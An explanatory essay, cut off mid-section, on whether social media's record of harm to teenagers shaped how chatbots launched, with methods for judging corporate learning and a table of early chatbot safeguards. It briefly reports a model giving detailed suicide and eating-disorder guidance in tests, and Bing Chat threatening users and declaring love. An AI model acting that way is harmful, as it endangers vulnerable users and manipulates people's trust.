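# Did lessons from social media harms shape how chatbots were deployed?

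## What had social media taught by the time chatbots reached the public?

Social media platforms are services where people post text, pictures and video for one another, and the company running them decides what each person sees and in what order. Facebook opened in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Instagram in 2010. Chatbots are programs that reply to a user's messages in ordinary language. Programmers had made simple ones for decades, but the first to reach a mass public was ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. By then the platforms had been making mistakes for nearly twenty years, many of which harmed children. Much of the record was public, including leaked research, regulators' fines and the findings of an inquest, so anyone designing a chatbot could read it.

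### Selling attention

Most platforms charge their users nothing. They sell advertisers the chance to appear between the posts, so that, roughly,

revenue = people per day × minutes per person × adverts per minute × price per advert.

A company can try to increase any of these, but too many adverts drive people away and advertisers negotiate the price, which leaves the number of people and the minutes they spend. The industry measures the first as daily active users, the number of people who use a product on a given day. The minutes are part of engagement, which means how often, how long and how intensely people use a product. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told a jury in August 2026 that the company makes no money from people who step away from the product (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in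 landmark trial*, Associated Press).

*Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, a March 2024 essay in Schneier on Security by data scientist Nathan Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier, traces the web's unplanned reliance on advertising to the lack of an easy way to charge a fraction of a cent for a page and to early users' habit of paying nothing. Advertising then created demand for data, because an advert aimed at the right person sells for more.

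Several familiar features increase the time people spend on social media. Like counts give people a reason to come back and check how their posts did. Infinite scroll loads new posts before the reader reaches the bottom, so there is never an obvious place to stop, and autoplay does the same for video. Notifications bring back people who have left. The ranked feed probably has the largest effect. Software predicts how likely a user is to watch, like or share each available post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Engineers choose between versions of all these features by A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares what they do. If engineers always keep the version that brings people back more often, they can, without intending any harm, end up with a feature that keeps a fourteen-year-old awake until two in the morning.

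### Why thirteen, and what moderators do

Almost every platform sets its minimum age at 13 because of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a privacy law the US Congress passed in 1998. COPPA requires an online service to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, but only if the service is aimed at children or actually knows the user is a child. The easiest course for other services was to ban under-13s in their terms of use and make little effort to check ages, since a company that never learned a user's age could say it didn't know the user was a child. Instagram did not ask new users for a birth date until December 2019. COPPA also did not protect people aged 13 to 17, who for years got more or less the same product as adults.

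Content moderation means setting rules for what may appear on a service and detecting, blocking or removing what breaks them. The departments that do this are usually called trust and safety. Policy staff write the rules. Software compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal images and scores other posts for likely violations. Users report what the software misses, and human reviewers, many of them contractors, decide the doubtful cases. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

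Moderation of this kind can miss harm because reviewers mostly judge one post at a time. A ranked feed delivers hundreds of posts, which can do harm together even if each one follows the rules.

### The record to November 2022

Facebook grew quickly in Myanmar before it hired more than a few moderators who could read Burmese; Reuters counted two in early 2015. In 2018 United Nations investigators said that social media had played a large part in spreading hatred of the Rohingya minority, and Facebook conceded that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence.

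Molly Russell, a London schoolgirl, died in November 2017, aged 14. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared some 16,300 Instagram posts, about 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. At her inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. That October, seven weeks before ChatGPT's release, he wrote to the government and to the platforms, including Meta. He raised concerns about the lack of age checks at sign-up, the lack of any separation between adults and children, the algorithms that had chosen material for her, and her parents' inability to see any of it.

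In September 2021, the year before the inquest, *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. On one slide, Instagram's researchers had written that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on most questions more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media does overall, but Facebook had studied the question, received an uncomfortable answer and kept it private. After the reports, a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation that led to the lawsuit Meta settled in 2026.

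In 2020 Instagram ran an experiment, Project Daisy, that hid like counts, after research had linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health for some teenagers. Meta has long called the results inconclusive. According to Platformer, the states in that lawsuit later produced evidence that Meta expected hidden likes to cost it 1 percent of advertising revenue, and alleged that it then declined to make them the default.

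Repairs did come. The table gives the main ones at Instagram, with what was going on around each.

| Date | Safeguard | What preceded or surrounded it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Ban on graphic images of self-harm | Molly Russell's father had spoken publicly in January |
| December 2019 | Birth date required from new users | US regulators had fined TikTok's predecessor and YouTube under COPPA that year |
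| July 2021 | New accounts of under-16s private by default | A British code on design for children took full effect in September |
| December 2021 | Optional reminders to take a break | Haugen had testified to the US Senate in October |
| March 2022 | Parental supervision, which families had to set up | The states were investigating |
| September 2024 | Teen Accounts, which applied protections automatically | The states had sued in October 2023 |

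Companies plan features months ahead, so the right-hand column does not prove that pressure caused any single change, but the pattern across all six suggests that it played a part. The protections also stayed optional for a long time. Few people adopted the reminders to take a break, Platformer notes, and supervision in 2022 helped only those families that went looking for it. Teen Accounts made profiles private and restricted messaging by default, and anyone under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen these settings. They arrived fourteen years after Instagram opened and nearly two years after ChatGPT did. Even then, Ortutay and Chan report, child safety experts and some former employees regarded Meta's safety features as little more than window dressing.

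### Six lessons

Put as instructions that an outsider could check a company against, the record comes to something like this:

1. Set protections for minors before launch, and switch them on by default.
2. Find out which users are children by some better means than asking them.
3. Do not select designs by return visits or time spent alone.
4. When the company's own research finds harm, act on it and let outsiders see it.
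5. Have moderation ready before the audience arrives, and look at what one user receives over weeks as well as at single items.
6. Do not let income depend on how much attention the product holds.

The first five lessons could have been written before ChatGPT existed. The British children's code of 2020 and the coroner's letter of October 2022 together contain the first two. The third and fourth come from the 2021 disclosures, and the fifth comes from Myanmar and the inquest.

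The sixth lesson was also known in 2022, but Sanders and Schneier gave the fullest statement of it for chatbots sixteen months after ChatGPT's release. That was late for a company deciding how to launch, but early enough to count as a warning, since the first American lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot came in October 2024. They named five harmful attributes of social media that AI shared: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. They expected advertising to be worse in chatbots than in search engines, because users would struggle to tell whether a chatbot had named a product because it was a good answer or because its maker had paid. On lock-in, they observed that an assistant that knows its user well is hard to leave, especially for someone who thinks of it as a friend or therapist. Their largest complaint was that governments left social media unregulated,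 which is a lesson for legislators, so companies can't be judged on it.

Some ideas about good practice emerged after 2022, so it would be unfair to judge that year's chatbot deployments by them. Béjar's demand that someone independent, rather than the company, measure the harm young people experience dates in this form from August 2026, as do the specific hours in Meta's settlement.

### Where the platforms stood in 2026

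No American jury had ruled on social media harms until March 2026, when two did so within two days. On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set penalties of $375 million. On 25 March a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a total of $6 million against them. That sum was trivial for either company, but thousands of similar suits were pending. The dates and sums come from the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

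In August the New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category more often applied to air pollution, and ordered it to pay a further $567 million. The order also capped under-18 accounts at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. New Mexico won a $25 billion judgment in a separate data privacy case, which Keller (2026) calls staggering in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*.

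Twenty-nine states brought the largest case, suing Meta in 2023. The trial of the first four states' claims opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. The states challenged the design of Meta's products and what the company had told the public about them, not users' posts, for which US law largely shields platforms from liability. Fortune (2026) reported that California's lawyer described Meta's business model as hooking users, holding them, harvesting their data and hiding the harm. Meta settled on 26 August, eight days into the trial, and the judge signed the agreement the same day. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

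The published totals differ. PPC Land added up the payment schedules and got a minimum of $12.19 billion and a maximum of $17.21 billion, paid over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta (2026) gives a figure of about $18 billion, which includes Texas's separate deal for more than $1 billion. Florida continued to litigate. Even the $17.21 billion maximum is less than a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

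The settlement also requires changes to the product. Users under 18 are limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined and can't use either from midnight to 6 am. Only a parent can lift these restrictions, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Notifications stop overnight and during school hours. Like counts are hidden by default, six years after Project Daisy. Teenagers can choose a feed without personal ranking and turn off autoplay. However, the daily limit doesn't count time spent on messaging or on videos of 22 minutes or longer.

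Oddly, the deal's strictness depends on Meta's competitors. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent duties, the limit falls to one hour per app, the night block runs from 10 pm to 7 am, and both last ten years instead of five. About $5 billion of the money also depends on these competitors. Keller knows of no precedent for a corporation paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok has since made a similar deal with Alabama, for $116.2 million at once and $183.8 million more if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments pretty weak compared with Meta's.

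The most exact terms concern age assurance, which covers any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a birth date to estimating age from behaviour or checking documents. Within a year, Meta must sort its users in the settling states into under-13s, teenagers and adults. If it uses a commercial method, it may mistake no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. The limits are looser for methods Meta builds itself, at first 7 and 14 percent. If the owner of a new account claims to be an adult and Meta has not assessed the claim within 14 days, it must treat the account as a teenager's. The checks will not require government identity documents, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that every adult must now go through age estimation too, and that Meta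 will end up holding more data about teenagers (EFF, 2026). These concerns are valid but hard to avoid, because a company cannot identify children without checking everyone.

Meta and the states will jointly choose an independent auditor, who will have access to internal data and staff and report every year for five years. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, complained that the states would have to keep the reports confidential. He is right about the full reports, but the auditor must publish a summary of each one.

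Meta's agreement leaves infinite scroll in place. It also keeps the ranked feed on unless a teenager or parent switches it off, though the advocacy group Fairplay wanted it off by default. Meetali Jain, who directs the litigation group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal relies too heavily on parents to police their children. Individuals and school districts keep their own claims against Meta but gain no right to sue if Meta breaks the agreement, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Most of the deadlines fall between late December 2026 and August 2027, so in early December 2026 nobody could tell whether the new limits reduce harm.

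The settlement also doesn't restrict what Meta's chatbots may say to minors. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that his state had won in court "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors", and that he had hoped to see the same in the national deal. Chatbots do appear in the definition of which new platforms can join the list of rivals whose conduct affects Meta's terms. A platform can join if it attracts enough teenagers, but a product that is mainly an AI chatbot can't, however many teenagers use it. Meta argued for binding its competitors because teenagers restricted on one app move to another. If so, some of the hours they lose on Instagram may go to chatbots, where none of these limits apply.

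## What would show that a company had learned?

The claim to test is that a company changed a practice because of a lesson from social media, a change called "lesson transfer" here. Anyone building a chatbot in 2022 could have read about social media's mistakes, but that does not mean anyone used what they read.

The main difficulty is showing that a company acted because of what happened with social media. In September 2025 OpenAI gave parents some control over their teenagers' ChatGPT accounts. The controls were much like those Instagram had introduced three and a half years earlier, and someone at OpenAI may have studied Instagram. But the parents of a 16-year-old who had died had just sued the company, and parental controls were already familiar from televisions and game consoles. Social scientists call this Galton's problem. When two societies share a custom, the custom alone doesn't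 show whether one copied the other or each arrived at it separately.

### Other reasons to add a safeguard

At least five other explanations compete with lesson transfer.

| Explanation | What it claims | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | A law, regulator or court required the change, or soon would | The change arrives near a deadline, and only where the law applies |
| The company's own scandal | A death, leak or lawsuit involving its own product forced its hand | The change follows within weeks and covers that particular harm |
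| Ordinary prudence | Any careful consumer business would do the same | Companies in unrelated industries have similar safeguards |
| Technical necessity | The product works badly, or costs too much, without it | Engineers would want it even if no user were at risk |
| Publicity | The company wanted to look careful | A prominent announcement, and little change in what users experience |

Technical necessity can explain some features that look like lessons from social media. Some chatbots stop answering, or switch to a weaker model, after a certain number of messages. These limits resemble the daily time limits in Meta's settlement, but every reply costs money to compute, so a company would ration replies even if it had learned nothing from social media.

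A company that only obeys a law inspired by Instagram's history doesn't count as having learned here, because it was legislators who drew the lesson. On the account in *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), the company has still received that lesson, since rules issued by governments and trade bodies are one of three ways that experience spreads between organisations. Organisations also pick up one another's habits through consultants and staff who change jobs, and schools, experts and trade publications pass on professional standards. Going well beyond what a law requires might count as learning by the company. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), by Antonina Vykhrest, a former member of TikTok's safety staff, draws a similar line between doing the least that avoids liability and doing the most that prevents harm while still meeting the company's objectives.

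### What counts as learning

Rose (1991), in *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, asked when a government programme that works in one place can transfer to another. Rose argued that people do not normally search for new knowledge, and start when they are dissatisfied with the way things are. In November 2022, OpenAI had a new product and little reason yet to be dissatisfied with it. If Rose is right, a protection that a company adds before anything has gone wrong is unusual, and is therefore better evidence of learning. Rose was also writing about programmes that had worked, whereas social media mostly offered failures and some repairs that nobody had shown to be effective. A chatbot maker could therefore more easily learn what to avoid than what to do instead.

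Lodge and James (2003) object in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research* that Rose and others have trouble separating lesson-drawing from ordinary policy-making. The objection is fair, because nearly everyone who designs a policy looks at what others have tried, and it is also why the five rivals need to be taken seriously.

Levitt and March define learning more strictly. They write that organisations learn "by encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior", where routines include rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. A chief executive's remark that social media went badly doesn't meet this definition, but a rule that no feature reaches teenagers until someone outside the growth team has tested it on teenagers' accounts would, and the rule would still apply after its author had left.

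People can carry lessons between companies too. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, joined Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in 2024. A hire like that gives a company access to what social media companies learned about harm, and equally to what they learned about bringing users back, but it shows only that the company had an opportunity to learn. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön add, in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, that insights held by only a few people are lost when they leave, a particular risk in software companies, where staff move often.

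Argyris and Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation changes its methods but keeps its goals, as a thermostat turns the heating on and off to hold a set temperature. In double-loop learning, the goals change too, as when someone resets the thermostat. A chatbot maker that adds a suicide filter but still chooses between models by how many users return the next day has shown only single-loop learning. Age checks and early moderation are also changes of method, so a company can adopt them and otherwise carry on as before. Giving up return visits as the measure of success, or attention as the source of income, would change the company's goals, so those lessons probably transfer less readily.

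Some changes involve no learning. Argyris and Schön argue that when one side wins a dispute simply because it is stronger, neither side is likely to gain a new understanding of what the dispute was about. A company that signs a settlement may be in that position.

Companies can also practise decoupling, which means adopting a policy or feature for show while everyday practice stays the same. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt respectable structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from daily work. In their account, inspection becomes a ceremony, data on performance are "eliminated or rendered invisible", and hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. A chatbot company could do something similar by announcing how many parental tools it has launched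 but never how many families use them. Meyer and Rowan did not think decoupling had to be cynical, since people inside the organisation often believe in the structure and work hard to get good results.

Expert councils are an obvious place to look for decoupling. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) recalls that Elon Musk announced a content moderation council when he bought Twitter, and that the company dissolved its existing advisory council two months later. It also notes that OpenAI's new mental health council is non-binding and that all but one of its members are based in North America, although the company's products reach more than 150 countries. Carozza and Nossel both sit on the Oversight Board that Meta created, so they have an interest in the subject, but the facts they cite are easy to check.

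### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to work out what caused what in a single case by examining the evidence within it. The method is useful here because nobody can rerun 2022 without Instagram to see what OpenAI would have done. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains it with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", about the death of a racehorse trainer, and uses tests based on categories that Stephen Van Evera published in 1997.

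An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing doesn't prove it. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze," someone drugs a stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton. Only a member of the trainer's household could have put curry on the menu, so Holmes rules out the main suspect, an outsider. That suspect had passed an earlier hoop test because he carried a possible murder weapon, but this didn't make him guilty. In the chatbot case, the simplest hoop test is chronological. A company other than Meta cannot have based a 2023 decision on a document that nobody outside Meta saw until 2026.

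Finding a smoking gun strongly confirms an explanation, but failing to find one weakens it only somewhat, because many guilty people hide the evidence. The curry is a smoking gun for the theory that the plot began in the trainer's household. A smoking gun for the theory that a company applied lessons from social media would be an email, sent before its chatbot launched, proposing to leave out a feature because it had harmed teenagers on Instagram.

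Weaker clues, which Collier calls straws in the wind, make an explanation only slightly more or less likely. The story's most famous clue, that the dog did nothing in the night, suggests that the dog knew the intruder but doesn't establish who the intruder was. A single piece of evidence can confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others, but this is rare in social science. Investigators usually have to combine several tests, as Holmes does before concluding that the horse was the killer.

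The labels also depend on what the investigator already believes. If only a trainer planning to maim a horse would carry a surgical knife, the knife in the victim's possession is a smoking gun. If trainers sometimes carry odd knives, it is a straw in the wind. The political scientist James Mahoney makes the general point that hoop tests and smoking guns both become straws in the wind when there is real doubt about the evidence. There is such doubt about most of the evidence on chatbots.

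Several explanations of a company's behaviour can be true at once. In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorses work by Sherry Zaks on how rival explanations may overlap. For example, a lawsuit could explain when a company acted, while Instagram's design explains what it built. The company would then have carried over the design from social media, but not the urgency.

### The five-part test

Timing and documents bear on where a safeguard came from. Cost, competition and measurement bear on whether it is real.

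1. *Did the safeguard come before the company's own incident or a law?* If so, two of the strongest rivals drop out. It counts against learning if a company had the relevant information for years and moved only after a death, a leak or a lawsuit, or in time for a legal deadline. The date that matters is when the company could see the law coming. Instagram made new accounts of under-16s private about five weeks before the British children's code took full effect, but the code had been public since 2020. Acting after another chatbot maker's tragedy is learning of a kind, though from chatbots, not social media.

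2. *Do documents or staff trace it to social media?* Blatter, in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, lists "confessions" next to smoking guns as a typical form of evidence in causal work. The most believable were written before any controversy, or cost their author something to admit. A document that gives a different reason counts against learning, such as a memo recording that the lawyers insisted.

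3. *Did the company keep it when it cost use or revenue?* Project Daisy, Instagram's trial of hidden like counts, shows what failure would look like, if the states' allegations about it are right. Quiet withdrawal is a bad sign, as is a move from "on by default" to "available in settings" after an A/B test has shown a fall in use. Many safeguards cost almost nothing, and keeping those says little about a company either way.

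4. *Did it survive competition?* A company can afford a strict rule while it has no serious rivals. What matters is whether the rule holds once a competitor with looser rules starts taking users. Dropping it then counts against learning, and so does a promise that binds only if competitors make it too. Meta's settlement, with its tougher terms if Snap, TikTok and YouTube fall in line, shows how seriously companies take this. If a law holds everyone to the same rule, competition has not tested it.

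5. *Does independent measurement show that it works?* Testers need to be free to publish, and to measure what users experience instead of whether a feature exists. If they register as 14-year-olds and meet the same harmful replies as before, that counts against the company. It doesn't tell decoupling apart from an honest attempt that failed. What the company does after seeing the result is a better guide to that.

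A company could do well on cost, competition and measurement because it is careful, without having learned anything from social media. Showing that it had learned from social media requires evidence of where its practices came from, either from a document that records the influence or from ruling out the other explanations one by one.

There may be no such document, or none that the public can see. Levitt and March observe that organisations leave much of their experience unrecorded because recording it is expensive, and that routines preserve a lesson without its history. For example, an engineer may follow a rule against streak counters without knowing that it came from a colleague who used to work at Snap. Lawyers also discourage staff from writing down the harms they worry about. Much of what the public knows about Meta's reasoning comes from documents that Frances Haugen copied and others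 that the states later obtained in court. Chatbot makers are younger and have had less time to be sued, so most of their internal files are still not public.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), which announced the controls for ChatGPT, is a typical case. It lists the nonprofit Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware among those the company had worked with, but never mentions social media as a reason for the controls. Yet the settings for teenagers reduce "viral challenges" and "extreme beauty ideals", which people had complained about on TikTok and Instagram for years. This overlap is weak evidence that OpenAI applied lessons from social media, and the missing acknowledgement is even weaker evidence that it did not. The omission would matter more if a court had forced a company to hand over all its design documents and none of them mentioned social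 media.

### Two clocks

People often compare the two industries by how long each took to add the same protection. Instagram opened on 6 October 2010 and introduced parental supervision 137 months later, on 16 March 2022, the date of its head's announcement, *Introducing Family Center and Parental Supervision Tools on Instagram and in VR* (Mosseri, 2022). ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and added parental controls almost 34 months later, on 29 September 2025. OpenAI was about four times as fast, so it seems natural to conclude that it had learned.

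But Instagram's tools were already eight and a half months old when ChatGPT launched. OpenAI didn't have to invent parental supervision or discover that teenagers might need it. Counting from launch gives the company credit for having arrived late. Instagram, for its part, could have looked at TikTok, which had offered a similar tool called Family Pairing since April 2020. The result depends on where one starts counting:

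| Clock starts at | Instagram | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 137 months | 34 months |
| 100 million users | 109 months | 32 months |
| First date when the product was open and another platform's tool was there to copy | 23 months | 34 months |
| The scandal just before the release | 6 months | 1 month |

In the third row, OpenAI was slower by almost a year. This comparison is the most relevant to whether companies applied earlier lessons, because it measures time from when a company had both users to protect and an example to follow. But it is weak evidence, because it covers only two products and one feature.

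The last row suggests that scandal prompted both companies to release parental controls. The Hill's *Instagram releases tools for parents to track teens’ activity* connected the 2022 release to months of scrutiny after Haugen's disclosures. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) reported that OpenAI's controls followed the wrongful-death suit by the parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025. This measure also depends on the starting date. Instagram took six months counting from Haugen's disclosures, but 38 counting from January 2019, when Molly Russell's father spoke publicly.

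The end point is also a little unclear, because the first versions of the parental controls differed. Instagram's were at first available only in the United States, and for the first few months only the teenager could send the invitation to set them up. OpenAI released its controls to all ChatGPT users at once, and parents could send the invitation. In both cases the teenager had to agree.

A day after adding parental controls to ChatGPT, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated video, with parental controls from the start. Parents could choose a feed without personalisation, block direct messages and control whether videos kept coming as the teenager scrolled. By then the company plainly knew the lessons of social media and could apply them at launch to a product that looked like social media. The launch doesn't show whether OpenAI thought those lessons applied to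 a chatbot, and because the Raine lawsuit was only weeks old, scandal could have prompted the controls.

### Working out the odds

Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, notes that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the standard mathematics for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It can be done in one line:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the company learned ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not).

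A memo from before the launch that cited Instagram's research as the reason for a particular safeguard would be evidence that the company had learned. As an illustration, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that such a memo would exist if the company had learned, and a 10 percent chance if it had not, since somebody might have cited Instagram to support a decision already made. The memo is then six times as likely if the company had learned. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 3 that it had, a probability of 25 percent, would move to 2 to 1, or 67 percent, after reading the memo. Someone who began at 1 to 10 would get only to 6 to 10, about 38 percent.

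The same arithmetic shows that the absence of a public memo is weak evidence that a company did not learn. An investigator who could read every file and found no such memo would multiply the odds by 40/90, which lowers the probability that the company learned from 25 percent to 13. An outsider sees a memo only if it leaks or a court releases it. If there is a one in ten chance of that, the outsider would see nothing 94 percent of the time when the company had learned and 99 percent of the time when it had not. Seeing nothing therefore lowers the probability only from 25 percent to 24.

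Press releases are also weak evidence. A company that had learned from social media might have an 80 percent chance of saying so, but one that hadn't might still have a 60 percent chance, because the claim sounds good. If we had put the chance that the company had learned at 25 percent, its statement would raise that to only about 31 percent.

Only independent evidence justifies multiplying the odds again. Two independent pieces of evidence as strong as the memo would bring the odds to 12 to 1. But a blog post, an interview repeating it and a news story about the interview are one piece of evidence, and multiplying by each of them would produce unjustified confidence.

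### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Levitt and March note that people overestimate the probability of events that happened and pay too little attention to how small their samples are. After a death, the warning signs look obvious. We can correct for this by holding a company only to what was public when it made its decision, so it helps to know when each lesson became public.

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a research preview, meant to gather feedback and reveal the system's strengths and weaknesses. According to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. It would be harsh to blame people who expected at most 100,000 testers for launching without parental controls. But their low expectations excuse the lack of controls for a few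 weeks at most, because ChatGPT had 100 million users after two months.

The choice of cases can decide the answer, because companies will look negligent in a list of chatbot lawsuits and thoughtful in a list of their own announcements. Harms that a company prevented are the hardest to find, since a feature that never shipped rarely leads to a lawsuit or a news story. The best available remedy is to decide beforehand to study the most widely used general assistants and companion chatbots, and to ask the same questions of each, whether or not it has been in the news.

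Comparing companies helps weaken some of the rival explanations. Chatbot makers operating in the same country in the same year had access to the same public record, used broadly similar technology and faced mostly the same laws. If one protected minors at launch and another did not, neither the law nor technical necessity is likely to explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't control for everything. A company that sells mainly to businesses loses little by excluding teenagers, while a companion app may depend on them. Companies also copy each other, so if five adopt the same safeguard, four may simply have imitated the first. Collier advises supplementing any comparison of matched cases with evidence from inside each case.

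Meta runs both social platforms and a chatbot, which allows a comparison within a single company. It could not claim to be unaware of what had happened on Instagram. Carozza and Nossel count roughly 80 pages of public rules for Meta's social platforms and just over three for its AI. Length is a crude measure, and a chatbot maker can build rules into the model's training instead of publishing them. But Vykhrest also points to a leaked Meta policy on romantic conversations between chatbots and minors. If companies failed to apply the lessons of social media mainly because they didn't know them, Meta's chatbot should have been among the most careful on the market.

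## What protections and promises did the first consumer chatbots launch with?

The table lists the protections that seven chatbots had when they launched to consumers, between 2017 and the end of 2023. Replika and Character.AI are companion chatbots, which companies build or market for friendship, romance or role-play. The other five are general assistants, meant for many tasks, though Snap put My AI in Snapchat, at the top of users' list of chats with friends.

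| Chatbot | Opened | Minimum age | Age check | Parental controls | Sexual or emotional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 2017 | 13, with a parent's permission under 18; 17+ in app stores | None | None | Offered as a friend or romantic partner; sexting on the paid plan |
| Character.AI | September 2022 | 13, or 16 in the EU | User's word | None | Romantic role-play allowed; filter on pornographic replies |
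| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 (terms by March 2023) | None | None | Adult content refused |
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023, by waiting list | 13 | Birth date on the Microsoft account | None of its own | Sexual content barred |
| My AI | 27 February 2023 for subscribers, 19 April for everyone | 13 | Birth date on the Snapchat account | Snapchat's Family Center, with no switch for My AI | Snapchat's existing content rules |
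| Bard | 21 March 2023, by waiting list | 18, until November 2023 | Birth date on the Google account | None | Sexually explicit content barred |
| Claude | 11 July 2023 | 18 | User's word | None | Sexually explicit content barred |

Replika's age rules are those of 2022, five years after it opened.

Most chatbot makers adopted the social media platforms' minimum age of 13, along with their reluctance to check it. No company did more than ask users about their age. If a company had a birth date, the user had typed it in, possibly years earlier and possibly falsely. The minimum age of 13 comes from COPPA, a privacy law, and has nothing to do with what is suitable for a chatbot to tell a 13-year-old.

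At launch, Google barred teenagers from Bard and Anthropic barred them from Claude. Google let teenagers in after eight months, with tighter limits on what Bard would tell them, which is the closest example in the table to protecting minors before launch. Google had good reason to remember that YouTube, which it owns, paid $170 million in 2019 over children's data. But a company that large may simply have been protecting its reputation, and Anthropic, which sold mainly to businesses, had little to lose by excluding teenagers. An age rule that a 15-year-old can get past by ticking a box protects the company at least as much as the child.

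Nearly all the rules in the last column are about sexual material. Users' attachment to chatbots was a separate problem, which some people at OpenAI had already encountered.

### The argument over Replika

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI was selling other companies access to its language model. One customer was Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka marketed as a "virtual friend" that could improve users' emotional wellbeing, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes what happened next.

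Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, said many users fell in love with their Replikas. Sexual exchanges were common. Use boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers looked at the app more closely. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

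OpenAI staff argued about companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some others thought it was risky to let Replika use the company's technology. Others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger later said that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

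Hindsight may have shaped Krueger's account, since it came after the lawsuits had begun and people tend to remember their own warnings well. But the tests and memos came before ChatGPT. OpenAI knew that lonely and distressed people would confide in its model, and that the model could give them dangerous answers.

OpenAI's response was narrower than the worry. The 2021 rule dealt with sex, while much of the debate had been about dependence. In January 2024, OpenAI banned others from building versions of ChatGPT dedicated to romantic companionship, which came closer to the problem but did not address how ChatGPT itself behaved with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not study ChatGPT users' emotional attachment until the autumn of that year.

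In February 2023, about eleven weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Bing Chat, a search assistant running on OpenAI's technology, made threats in long conversations and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Until then, OpenAI could reasonably have thought that such problems were limited to companion apps, since nobody was marketing ChatGPT as a companion. On 17 February, ten days after Bing Chat's launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, explaining that long ones could confuse the model. It then raised the limit in steps. The episode started another discussion inside OpenAI, this time about models that might manipulate people.

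This lesson came from chatbots, however, rather than social media. Krueger's objection to training chatbots to keep users "coming back" would apply equally to Instagram, but the published account doesn't show anyone in the debate citing Instagram. The Replika episode proves that OpenAI had been warned, but it doesn't establish whether social media had any influence.

### Italy orders an age check

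Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator to act. It had no special power over chatbots, so it used the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018. It reasoned that Luka could not rely on a contract to process children's data because children in Italy cannot make such a contract.

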